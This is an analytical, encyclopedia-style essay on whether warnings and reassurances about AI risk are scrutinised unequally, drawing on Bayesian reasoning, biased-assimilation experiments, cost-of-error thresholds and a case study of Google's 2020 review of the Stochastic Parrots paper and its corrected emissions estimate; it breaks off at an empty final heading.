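# Asymmetric scrutiny of outside critics' and AI developers' technical claims about risk

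## The question and the terms it needs

Asymmetric scrutiny is the habit of testing claims with one kind of conclusion more strictly than equally well supported claims with the opposite conclusion. In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), the complaint is that warnings and reassurances are held to different standards. A warning is a claim that an AI system or a line of development could cause serious harm. The most severe warnings concern catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or the permanent loss of human control. A reassurance is a claim that such harm is impossible, very unlikely or too distant to act on. Both often rest on statements about how the technology works or how fast it will improve, and people on both sides have got such statements wrong.

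According to the complaint, listeners often reject an outsider's whole warning about a danger because it contains a technical mistake, while a reassurance is often kept after a technical claim behind it fails, sometimes with a new claim to support it. Statements with known dates can show, at least in part, whether this happens and whether AI companies and their allies do it.

David Sacks, a technology investor who was also the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave an example in August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote in a statement that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces in full. He meant narratives that assumed a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and becomes superintelligent. Sacks instead saw the leading models clustering around similar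 test scores and repeatedly overtaking one another. From one failed prediction, he concluded that a whole set of warnings had failed. He then reassured readers with technical claims of his own, including that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives and that people had to prompt them heavily and check their output. He added that the situation could change.

### Premise, link and conclusion

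An argument like this has three parts, and a critic can attack any of them. The technical premise is a checkable statement about how AI works or will progress. The conclusion is a claim about risk. The link is the step meant to lead from the premise to the conclusion, and speakers usually leave it unstated. Sacks's premise was that the leading models performed alike, and his conclusion was that the apocalyptic warnings were mistaken. The link was that such warnings hold only if one model pulls far ahead. Someone could accept the premise and still reject the link, because AI might help a novice make a biological weapon even if no model pulls ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that kind of help.

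Philosophers have studied these attacks as part of defeasible reasoning, which gives real support to a conclusion without guaranteeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the main ideas to Stephen Toulmin, whose "warrant" is roughly the link described above, and to John Pollock. Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which give a reason to think the conclusion is false, from undercutting defeaters, which give a reason to doubt that the premises support it in this case. If a vase looks red and someone then notices a red lamp shining on it, the lamp undercuts the inference from look to colour without showing that the vase is some other colour.

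Disproving a premise has the same limited effect. Suppose a resident of a town below a dam warns that the dam will burst because the builders used concrete from a bad quarry, but delivery records show that the concrete came from somewhere else. The resident has lost the reason for the warning, but the dam may still have a crack in its foundations. Now suppose the water company announces that the dam is safe because its spillway can carry the largest flood on record, but a surveyor finds that it can carry only half that. The company has lost its reason for calling the dam safe, but the dam may still stand for a century. In both cases the townspeople must rely on whatever other evidence they have. A neighbour who declares the dam sound because the resident was wrong about the quarry commits what logicians call the argument from fallacy. So does anyone who treats the neighbour's mistake as proof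 that the dam will burst.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the point into probabilities. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the expert's argument about it is sound. An expert who calculates the chance of X has really calculated the chance of X given A. The chance a reader needs is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

where ¬A means that the argument has a flaw. In their worked example an expert report puts the catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader allows one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The total comes to just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Even an argument that a catastrophe is impossible only sets P(X | A) to zero, which leaves the second half of the sum untouched.

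The correction also applies to warnings, since Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers an extremely high estimate just as it raises an extremely low one. In an invented example, a warning puts the chance of disaster at 99%. A reader who thinks the argument has a one-in-ten chance of being flawed, and who would otherwise put disaster at 5%, arrives at just under 90%. If somebody then finds the flaw, P(A) drops to zero and only the reader's estimate without the argument remains. That estimate is 5% for the warning and one in a thousand for the one-in-a-billion reassurance, which is a million times the reassurance's original figure.

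A supporting premise is one the conclusion rests on, so its failure should change the speaker's estimate of the risk. Many technical remarks are only illustrations, which a speaker can correct without changing that estimate. A speaker may also have had two independent arguments from the start, in which case losing one leaves much of the confidence in place. So continuing to offer a reassurance after a premise fails does not by itself show motivated reasoning, the weighing of evidence according to the conclusion one wants. Unequal scrutiny can even be rational, for instance where high stakes justify a lower bar for warnings, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues.

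### How developers build and use language models

**Next-token prediction.** A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number called a weight. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is called a base model. To produce text, the model assigns its probabilities, software picks a token and adds it to the end, and the model runs again on the longer text. What the model learned is stored in its weights, so it does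 not search its training data as it produces text. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, a sceptical article from 2023, wrongly describes ChatGPT as scanning a vast dataset to produce its sentences. This mistake does little to weaken the article's argument that a chatbot is no more conscious than a phone's autocorrect, because that argument hardly depends on where the learned patterns are stored.

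**Reinforcement-learning post-training.** After pre-training, developers train the model further, partly by scoring its answers and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may reflect which answers people prefer, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Developers have used this training to produce "reasoning systems", which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. The finished model still produces one token at a time, but its training has favoured high-scoring answers as well as continuations typical of the training text. An accurate description of pre-training can therefore leave out much of what shaped the finished model.

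**Agents.** An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs become actions. A user states a goal, the model writes a command, and the surrounding software carries it out, perhaps by opening a web page or running a program. The result goes back to the model as new text, and the loop continues until the model stops or somebody stops it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents as "designed to pursue goals", which users often specify in ordinary language. Shin (2023) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen reassuring readers that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", because it is not alive. Andreessen was denying that software has the drives of a living creature, Sacks was denying that it sets its own objectives, and an agent pursues an objective that somebody typed in, so all three could be true together. Andreessen's conclusion depends on whether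 a system needs drives of its own to do harm in pursuit of a goal it was given, which he leaves open.

**Scaling** means improving models by increasing computation, data and model size. For years this mostly meant larger pre-training runs. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a growing share of the gains has come from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, when a model works longer on a problem. The word now covers several activities, so nobody can judge a prediction that "scaling will stop working" without knowing which one it refers to. The gains from larger pre-training runs could shrink while models kept improving in other ways.

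### Who is speaking

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. A developer is a company that builds them, or someone speaking as its employee. An outside critic is someone who warns about a developer's technology but doesn't work for that developer. Investors, officials and academics need separate labels because their statements are poor evidence of how developers treat technical claims. One person can have more than one label. For example, Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) introduces Sacks as a founder, an investor and a White House adviser.

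Many famous reassurances come from people who do not build frontier systems. Andreessen co-founded the investment firm a16z, whose page *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023) presents his essay as an attempt to dispel fears about AI. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "profound category error", and AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes the passage at greater length. Some reassurances about extinction come from the industry's harshest critics. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender call the threat to humanity imaginary, partly on the technical premise that language models neither understand text nor reason. The same article warns of wrongful arrests, discrimination and surveillance, so whether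 Hanna and Bender count as reassuring or warning depends on which claim is under discussion.

Developers have reassured people too. Yann LeCun, while a senior scientist at Meta, called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else" in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. But some of the starkest warnings come from inside the companies. Hundreds of industry leaders signed a 2023 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation,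 told a lecture audience in November 2026 that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them.

The science writer Philip Ball reverses the usual complaint. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he treats the extinction story as one that the AI industry has imposed on the public. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he discounts people in the industry because most of their predictions have been wrong. A poor forecasting record is a fair reason to trust a forecaster less, but not to think the forecast event impossible. This applies whether the forecaster works at an AI laboratory or protests against one.

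Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, uses the labels more carefully in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who had said on television that humanity might not survive five years. Marcus rejected the forecast but defended Coxon against personal attacks. He accepted Coxon as a witness to what people at those companies think, but held that some of his other claims were outside his expertise.

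### Four questions for every case

Four questions, in the same order each time, make it possible to compare a developer's reassurance with a critic's warning:

1. What did the speaker claim, and when?
2. What conclusion about risk did the speaker draw from it?
3. What happened to the claim?
4. What did the speaker then say about the risk?

The date matters because a statement about what AI cannot do may be true of one model and false of the next. The exact wording of a prompt matters because it lets others rerun the test. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* reports giving a later version of GPT-3 the same prompts, word for word, that Marcus had used to show the failings of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It also reports trying a similar example for each prompt, in case OpenAI had fed the model Marcus's own.

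Sacks's statement shows how much work it can take to answer the later questions. Within weeks, Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* objected that progress was still rapid despite the disappointment over one release. In early November 2026, according to The Business Times, the research firm METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as a year before. Extra computing power could not explain the acceleration, which the newspaper attributes to AI getting better at helping Anthropic improve its models. That counts against Sacks's view that predictions of self-improvement had come to nothing. It doesn't contradict his observation about clustering, since several companies can speed up together, and it falls well short of showing the runaway leader he was arguing against.

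In January, Fortune (2026) reported him warning that pessimism about AI could make America lose the race, so he had plainly not softened his position. But he said this ten months before METR's estimate, so it cannot show how he would respond to that estimate.

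## How unequal scrutiny works, and when it is justified

Psychologists have tested for unequal scrutiny by giving people research reports that use the same method but reach different results. If readers judged only the method, their ratings would not depend on the result. When researchers recruited both sides of a dispute, people on both sides scrutinized the reports unequally. None of the experiments took place inside an AI company, so they are evidence only of a general human habit.

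### Same method, different result

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other finding that they don't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states. The researchers varied which method went with which result between students, so a preference for one method could not explain a preference for one result.

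On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of capital punishment rated the conduct of the pro-deterrence study at 1.5 and that of the anti-deterrence study at −1.6. Opponents rated both negatively, but gave −2.1 to the pro-deterrence study and only −0.3 to the one that supported their view.

The students first saw only a card with the result, and both camps reported moving towards whatever they had just read. Supporters who saw the no-deterrence result reported moving 0.7 points against capital punishment. The students then read how the researchers had done the study, what critics said about it and how the researchers replied. This detail gave supporters something to argue with, and they then reported a shift of 0.7 points in favour.

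Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got similar ratings. When supporters rated how well each study was conducted, they scored the one that supported their view 3.24 points higher than the one that opposed it, compared with 3.1 points higher in 1979. The gap for opponents was 2.81 points, compared with 1.8 in 1979.

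The 1979 experiment's more famous claim, that mixed evidence drives people further apart, has held up less well. Lord and his colleagues had only asked the students how much their own views had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found substantial bias in how people rated essays on two controversial issues, but the polarization disappeared when they measured opinions directly before and after the reading, as Gerber and Green (1999) recount in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*. Guess and Coppock report that no replication with a direct measure has found polarization, although Gerber and Green mention a 1995 study of capital punishment that did observe it. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* calls the effect "real but infrequent".

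Guess and Coppock also randomly varied how many studies on each side people read, which provided a comparison that the original lacked. Among people with moderate opinions, each pro-deterrence study raised belief in deterrence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each opposing study lowered it by about as much. People can evidently call an unwelcome study badly done and still shift their views slightly towards its conclusion.

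Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, ran a similar test on professionals. He sent a short paper about an invented experiment to 75 guest reviewers of the Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis, which championed behaviourist psychology, and got 67 reviews back. The paper asked whether children who are rewarded for solving puzzles lose interest once the rewards stop, which behaviourists almost uniformly denied. Every referee read the same introduction and method. Some then saw results in which the rewarded children stayed interested, while others saw the same curves with the labels swapped, so that reward appeared to do harm. One referee in the first group called the paper "a very fine study", while one in the second found "so many problems with this paper, it is difficult to decide where to begin". On a scale from 0 to 6, referees gave the method an average of 4.2 when the result suited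 behaviourism and 2.4 when it didn't.

Mahoney had also made an accidental mistake. The method section described eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible, and the tables showed data for 12. Of the referees who read the unwelcome result, 71.4% pointed out the contradiction, compared with 25% of those who read the welcome one. This closely parallels the complaint about AI, because both versions contained the same mistake and readers mostly noticed it when they disliked the conclusion.

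The groups were small, though, and the percentages are consistent with three referees out of 12 and ten out of 14. The pattern reversed among other referees, who received ambiguous data with a discussion arguing for one side. When the discussion favoured behaviourism, 53.8% of them noticed the error, compared with 28.6% when it did not.

A larger trial by Emerson and colleagues is consistent with Mahoney's main result. According to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), they gave 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals a report of a clinical trial that found either a difference between treatments or none. The reviewers detected more errors in the no-difference version and rated the other version's methods more highly. But preferring positive findings is different from favouring a theory one already holds, and the preference may be weaker than this trial suggests. Discover's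 *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results* describes a later field experiment with dummy submissions that found a real but not huge preference. Earlier experiments of that kind had generally found larger effects.

Scientific training does not remove the habit. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested advanced graduate students in the sciences and then practising scientists on opposite sides of the controversy over extrasensory perception. Both groups gave higher ratings to reports that agreed with them. Gerber and Green note that parapsychologists and their critics alike marked down studies that contradicted them. Koehler invented the scientific issues the students considered and induced their opinions himself, so career interests and old loyalties can hardly explain the students' ratings.

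People scrutinize claims unequally partly because they stop checking sooner when the answer suits them. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, produce more material to refute them, and judge them weaker. Decision Science News, in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, describes a 1992 experiment in which Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people that a paper strip would test their saliva for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. People who got the unwelcome result were more willing to test themselves again. In the same account, other participants turned over cards to learn about a student. Those who liked him kept looking for something that would let them speak well of him, while those who disliked him stopped after a few cards. Participants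 could favor the conclusion they preferred in this way without misreading a strip or a card.

### What a reader sees afterwards

To see how unequal scrutiny affects a public debate, suppose reviewers examine 100 warnings and 100 reassurances, and half of each are flawed. The reviewers catch 90% of the flawed warnings but only 30% of the flawed reassurances, and they never reject a sound claim.

| | Warnings | Reassurances |
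|---|---|---|
| Examined | 100 | 100 |
| Flawed at the start | 50 | 50 |
| Flawed and caught | 45 | 15 |
| Survive review | 55 | 85 |
| Flawed among the survivors | 5 (9%) | 35 (41%) |

Someone who sees only the claims that survived review will see 85 reassurances and 55 warnings. She may conclude that the evidence favors reassurance, even though the two sides started out equal. If she knows that 40 of the 140 surviving claims are flawed and trusts them all equally, she will give each a 29% chance of being wrong, which is far too high for the warnings and too low for the reassurances.

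Going through the rejected claims would mislead her further. Both sides made the same number of mistakes, but she would find 45 warnings and 15 reassurances exposed as wrong, and might conclude that critics make three times as many mistakes as the people who reassure. The number of exposed mistakes depends on how hard people looked as well as on how many mistakes were made.

In general, if a fraction f of the claims are flawed to begin with and reviewers catch a fraction c of the flawed ones, then the flawed share of the survivors is

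f(1 − c) / (1 − fc)

If half the claims were flawed and the invented reviewers caught flaws at the same rates as Mahoney's referees, 71.4% for unwelcome claims and 25% for welcome ones, flaws would remain in 22% of the surviving unwelcome claims and 43% of the surviving welcome ones. A reader needs to know both catch rates to correct for the difference, but can't learn them from the published claims. An editor could measure them by planting the same error in claims of both kinds, which is roughly what Mahoney did by accident.

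### When a claim deserves a harder look

Unequal scrutiny can also be sensible. A physicist who receives plans for a perpetual-motion machine looks for the mistake, and is right to trust them less than plans for a water pump.

Gerber and Green give a more everyday case. A supervisor has looked over an employee's work, asked a dozen co-workers about him and concluded that he is doing a poor job. Then another co-worker reports that he is very capable. Nothing marks this report as less reliable than the other twelve, but given the evidence she already has, the supervisor can reasonably suspect that this co-worker is a bad judge or happened to see an unusually good performance.

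Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives the same answer. Let μ be the supervisor's estimate before the last report and x the rating in that report. Each has a variance, which measures how uncertain it is: σ₀² for the estimate and σ₁² for the report. In the simple model that Gerber and Green use,

new estimate = μ + (x − μ) × σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁²)

The fraction at the end is the weight the new report deserves. Suppose the supervisor relies only on the twelve earlier reports, which are independent and equally reliable. They average 3 out of 10, and the new one says 8. The weight is then 1/13, and her estimate rises from 3 to about 3.4. If she had heard only one earlier report, and it said 3, the weight would be 1/2 and her estimate would rise to 5.5.

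A difference in catch rates does not prove that reviewers are biased. Suppose that 80 of the 100 warnings are flawed, but only 20 of the 100 reassurances are. Reviewers with the same unequal catch rates would let through 28 warnings, 8 of them flawed (29%), and 94 reassurances, 14 of them flawed (15%). The surviving warnings would still be less reliable than the surviving reassurances, even after much harsher review.

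The philosopher Thomas Kelly distinguishes the sensible practice of examining an argument more closely because one doubts its conclusion from rejecting the argument for that reason alone. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, he imagines Socrates offering an argument for the immortality of the soul to Cebes, who does not believe in it. Cebes might reason that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a flaw, and look no further. Kelly calls this dogmatism and thinks it is generally unreasonable. Or Cebes might suspect a flaw, examine the argument more closely than he otherwise would, and find a word that changes meaning halfway through. He would not have found the flaw without his prior disbelief, but he rejects the argument because of the flaw, which anyone can check.

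A discovery can be legitimate even when a wish prompted it. Kelly gives the example of the philosopher Robert Nozick, who openly wanted to find mistakes in arguments against free will because he wanted to be able to conclude that people have it. If Nozick found a real mistake, it counted as much as if someone who wanted those arguments to succeed had found it. Similarly, if an AI company finds a real error in a warning, the error still counts, even though the company has an interest in discrediting the warning.

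Data work the same way as arguments. People who dislike a finding look for another explanation of it, and if they find a plausible one, the finding really does give less support to the original explanation. Kelly also distinguishes the decision to investigate from the resulting belief. How long to spend on an argument is a practical question, so a person with a plane to catch may reasonably stop early, but how confident to be afterwards depends on the evidence. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) describes Kelly as holding that selective scrutiny is practically rational.

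But Cebes learns nothing about the unexamined arguments on his own side by finding a flaw in Socrates' argument. If he rejects ten arguments for immortality after close study and keeps ten against it after a quick glance, he is entitled to each rejection but not to the conclusion that his side argues better.

The defence also requires the prior belief to rest on evidence. The supervisor may discount the last report because twelve others support her opinion. If she had simply disliked the employee, she could have written down the same estimate of 3 out of 10 with the same small variance, and the formula would have discounted the report just as much. Kelly gives the example of two equally reliable authorities who contradict each other. A dogmatist who consults one first will dismiss the other as misleading, so his final belief may depend on something as arbitrary as whose office was nearer.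 A belief can also outlast the evidence that once supported it, and it then no longer justifies extra suspicion.

Wanting a conclusion to be true is not evidence for it either. Kunda (1990) distinguishes reasoning that aims at accuracy from "directional" reasoning, which aims at a particular conclusion. Her 1987 experiment, which Gerber and Green describe, separates what people want from what they expect. She gave scientific evidence that coffee damages women's health to coffee drinkers and non-drinkers who had roughly the same prior opinions about whether it is harmful. The women who drank coffee were less convinced. Because the two groups started from similar opinions, the Bayesian defence does little to explain the difference. Knowing that one's judgments will be checked may partly correct this bias. In another experiment that Gerber and Green review, people's ratings of death-penalty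 research closely followed their existing attitudes, except among those who knew that the researchers would compare their judgments with an expert panel's.

A reviewer of AI warnings who cites prior evidence therefore has to say what that evidence is. The number of errors that earlier reviewers found in warnings is not enough, because the reviewers in the example who exposed 45 warnings and 15 reassurances had not searched both equally. A long history of failed doomsday predictions is better evidence and gives some reason for suspicion. But the two sides disagree about how far that history applies to machines that might outthink people, and nobody has enough past cases to settle the question.

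Even a well-founded prior justifies only closer scrutiny, not treating the same mistake as serious in one paper and trivial in another. Mahoney's behaviourists may have had good reason to read the paper with unwelcome results more closely, but both papers made the same mistake, since eight children can't be divided into triads.

Under the Bayesian rule, the supervisor must also move her estimate at least slightly towards the unwelcome report, however strong her prior. According to Gerber and Green, someone who reads contrary evidence and becomes more convinced of their original view has usually departed from the rule. They allow exceptions, such as when people disagree about which of several sources is more precise. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, go further and argue that people can evaluate evidence without bias and still polarize.

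### The cost of being wrong

Prior evidence is one reason to test some claims harder than others, and the harm a mistake would do is another. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists must make ethical judgments when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so someone has to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. The philosopher Heather Douglas, who has built on this idea, credits several philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* with noticing that values could not be completely excluded even from the part of science that was supposed to depend on reason and evidence alone.

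A simple calculation shows what follows for AI. Suppose an official must decide whether to allow the release of a system that has a probability p of being dangerous. Release costs H if the system is dangerous, and holding it back costs D if it is safe. Release has the lower expected cost only when pH is less than (1 − p)D, which means

p < D / (D + H)

If releasing a dangerous system is as bad as holding back a safe one, the threshold for holding a system back is a 50% probability of danger. If releasing a dangerous system is 99 times worse, the threshold falls to 1%. A reassurance then has to bring the probability below 1%, while a warning only has to keep it above 1%. Reassurances therefore face the stricter test, whereas critics complain that their warnings do.

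One answer to Rudner is that scientists can report p and leave the decision to somebody else. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was flawed, but rebuilds it for scientists who advise governments. Steele argues that these scientists cannot avoid value judgments in practice. Even on that view, high stakes justify acting on weaker evidence but do not make that evidence stronger. If somebody disproves a warning's main premise, p should fall by however much depended on that premise, no matter how terrible the predicted outcome.

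Holding back safe systems does harm too. An official who applies the 1% threshold to a hundred systems, each with a 2% chance of being dangerous, will hold back all of them, and on average 98 will be safe. That may be the right policy if H is 99 times D. But some of the 98 might have helped doctors or saved people drudgery, and after dozens of false alarms the public may ignore a true one. If such losses make D larger, so that releasing a dangerous system is only nine times worse than holding back a safe one, the threshold rises to 10% and the official will let all hundred go ahead. Sacks's fear that pessimism could make America lose the AI race amounts to a claim that D is large, and it needs evidence as much as any claim about H.

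The size of the possible disaster also can't settle the matter by itself. As H grows, the threshold approaches zero, and if human extinction counts as infinitely bad, no reassurance is enough while any doubt remains. The same rule would also rule out holding the system back if doing so carried its own small chance of extinction, perhaps because a more careless company took the lead. An official who faces a chance of catastrophe either way has to compare the probabilities, and needs equally careful checks of the arguments for each.

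## Google's review of the Stochastic Parrots paper

In November 2020 Google told several of its researchers to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take their names off it. The head of its research division later said the paper had ignored relevant work, including work on how much energy such models need. In April 2021 Google researchers reported that an energy estimate the paper had drawn on was 88 times too high, and in 2022 they forecast that the carbon footprint of training would shrink within the decade.

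### September to December 2020

The paper began with messages between the linguist Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team. Five more authors joined, four of them from Google. In the slides for a talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) describes it as a survey and position paper with no new data or experiments. The paper covered the energy and money that large models consume, the difficulty of checking their enormous training texts, and the research neglected in favor of building bigger models. It also called a language model a "stochastic parrot", which stitches words together without reference to meaning, an idea that others later used to dismiss catastrophic risk.

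According to Bender, the paper cleared Google's internal "pub-approve" process before the authors submitted it to a conference on fairness and accountability, whose deadline was 7 October. They also sent it to more than 30 people for comments. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, knew about it that month. Simonite (2021), in the Wired investigation *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, quotes Dean telling Gebru that he "would definitely learn from reading it".

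In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, gave Gebru about a week to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru's manager had a document listing the objections but was instructed to read it to her, not send it. According to Gebru's memory and her notes from the time, on which Simonite relies, the document proposed no specific edits, said the paper was too bleak and "casual" about some topics, and claimed that Google had engineered all its uses of language models to avoid the pitfalls described. Gebru did not get a written copy of this sweeping claim to examine.

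Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how the authors could revise the paper. On 1 December she offered to take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once her team was settled. The same day she told an internal mailing list for women that the company was "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the offer on 2 December, told Gebru that her employment should end sooner than she had proposed, and criticised the message to the list. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. The emails show that she offered to leave later if Google did not meet her conditions, and that the company ended her employment at once.

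Dean gave Google's reasons the next day in an email to staff, reproduced in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored too much relevant research. He said it discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later work showing "much greater efficiencies", and raised concerns about bias without considering recent work on reducing it. He also complained that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the deadline, when Google required two weeks, and that it had gone out before reviewers could respond. This is compatible with Bender's account, since Dean acknowledged that the paper had been approved and objected only that the approval came too early. Gebru said in her email to the mailing list that she had alerted the public relations and policy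 staff before she began writing, and that in two months they had only asked her for updates.

The complaint about missing research is harder to reconcile with Google's usual practice. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* quotes Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, saying that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". The magazine obtained a draft with 128 references and found that it mentioned several efforts to make models smaller and cheaper, and to measure their biases, but argued that these were not enough. So the draft did not ignore efficiency research altogether, though it may well have missed important parts.

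The conference accepted the paper on 22 December. Bender reports that the primary reviewers had finished before the story reached the press, so they judged the work without knowing who wrote it. The published version lists four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", because Google still would not let its employees appear with their affiliations. Acceptance is good evidence that the paper met the ordinary standard of its field, but not that every figure taken from earlier work was correct.

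### The 626,000-pound estimate

The best-known figure came from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). The researchers, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted their colleagues to notice the financial cost and carbon emissions of language software. They measured the power several models drew during short training runs, then used published training times to estimate the cost and emissions of full runs.

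Their largest estimate was for a neural architecture search, in which software tries out many designs for a network and keeps the best. Google researchers had run such a search to improve the Transformer, the design behind most language models, and named the winner the Evolved Transformer. They had published the number of training steps, 979 million, but not the energy. Strubell and colleagues therefore assumed that each step cost as much as a step in training a full-size model. On a machine with eight P100 graphics chips, 300,000 steps of the large Transformer took 84 hours, so the whole search would take 274,120 hours. The rest is multiplication:

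274,120 hours × 1.515 kilowatts × 1.58 ≈ 656,000 kilowatt-hours

656,000 kilowatt-hours × 0.954 pounds ≈ 626,000 pounds of CO2

The factor of 1.58 adds the energy an average data centre uses for cooling and other overheads, and 0.954 pounds is the average emission per kilowatt-hour of American electricity. The total is 284 metric tons, about five times the lifetime emissions of a car, including its fuel.

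This estimate is for the whole search, which the calculation treats as more than 3,000 complete trainings. The same paper puts the emissions from training the large Transformer once at 192 pounds. Many readers missed the distinction. MIT Technology Review told its readers to treat the estimates, including this one, as the minimum emissions from training a model once.

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues examined the search itself in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). Most of them, including Dean, worked at Google, so they could find out which machines had run the search and for how long.

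| | Strubell and colleagues' estimate | Patterson and colleagues' figure |
|---|---|---|
| What the search trained | Full-size models | Small stand-in tasks |
| Processor | P100 graphics chip | Google's TPU v2 |
| Factor for overheads | 1.58 | 1.10 |
| Energy | 656 megawatt-hours | 7.5 megawatt-hours |
| CO2 per kilowatt-hour | 0.433 kg | 0.431 kg |
| Total CO2 | 284 metric tons | 3.2 metric tons |

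The main mistake concerned the search method. Google's software had compared designs on a small task and scaled up only the winners, so the estimate of computation was 18.7 times too high. More efficient chips and cooling account for a further factor of about five, which brings the total overestimate to 88-fold. The clean electricity that Google often stresses played almost no part in this correction, because the data centre that ran the search emitted as much carbon per kilowatt-hour as the American average.

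Google was right about this, and the error was large. It was also right that people had spread the error and made it worse. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, found papers that reported the search's emissions as those from training the medium-sized Evolved Transformer. Training it emitted 2.4 kilograms, so their figures were too high by a factor of about 120,000. Efficiency had also improved quickly, as Dean had said. GLaM, a Google model from 2021, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 with about a fourteenth of the emissions.

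But this does not show that Google blocked the paper because of the 88-fold error. In his email, Dean complained about missing research on efficiency and did not mention the error, which Google researchers made public more than four months later. Outsiders were unlikely to find it, because the original description of the search did not make it obvious that small stand-in tasks had been used. Patterson and colleagues called the faulty estimates "understandable given the lack of access to internal information". The Stochastic Parrots team had less excuse than most, since five of its seven members worked at Google, which had run the search, and could have asked. Google's reviewers could also have asked, and told the team about the error. The paper would then have needed a corrected number and some added references.

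The conclusion also probably didn't depend on the number. The 2021 paper estimates that training GPT-3 emitted 552 metric tons, nearly twice the mistaken figure for the search, so a single training run could emit hundreds of tons by the time Gebru and Bender were writing. A better objection is that hundreds of tons is not very much. GPT-3's training emitted about as much as three round trips by a passenger jet between San Francisco and New York, and used roughly 0.012% of Microsoft's energy for 2020. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors were asking whether people in the Maldives or Sudan should suffer climate harm from English-language models that do little for them. That question of fairness remains if the footprint is smaller, but it is less pressing.

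Bender's slides from September 2022 still list 284 tons as the emissions of a "Transformer model training procedure", without mentioning the search or the correction published 17 months earlier. She had updated other slides with newer models. She may have corrected the figure aloud.

### Google's forecast for training emissions

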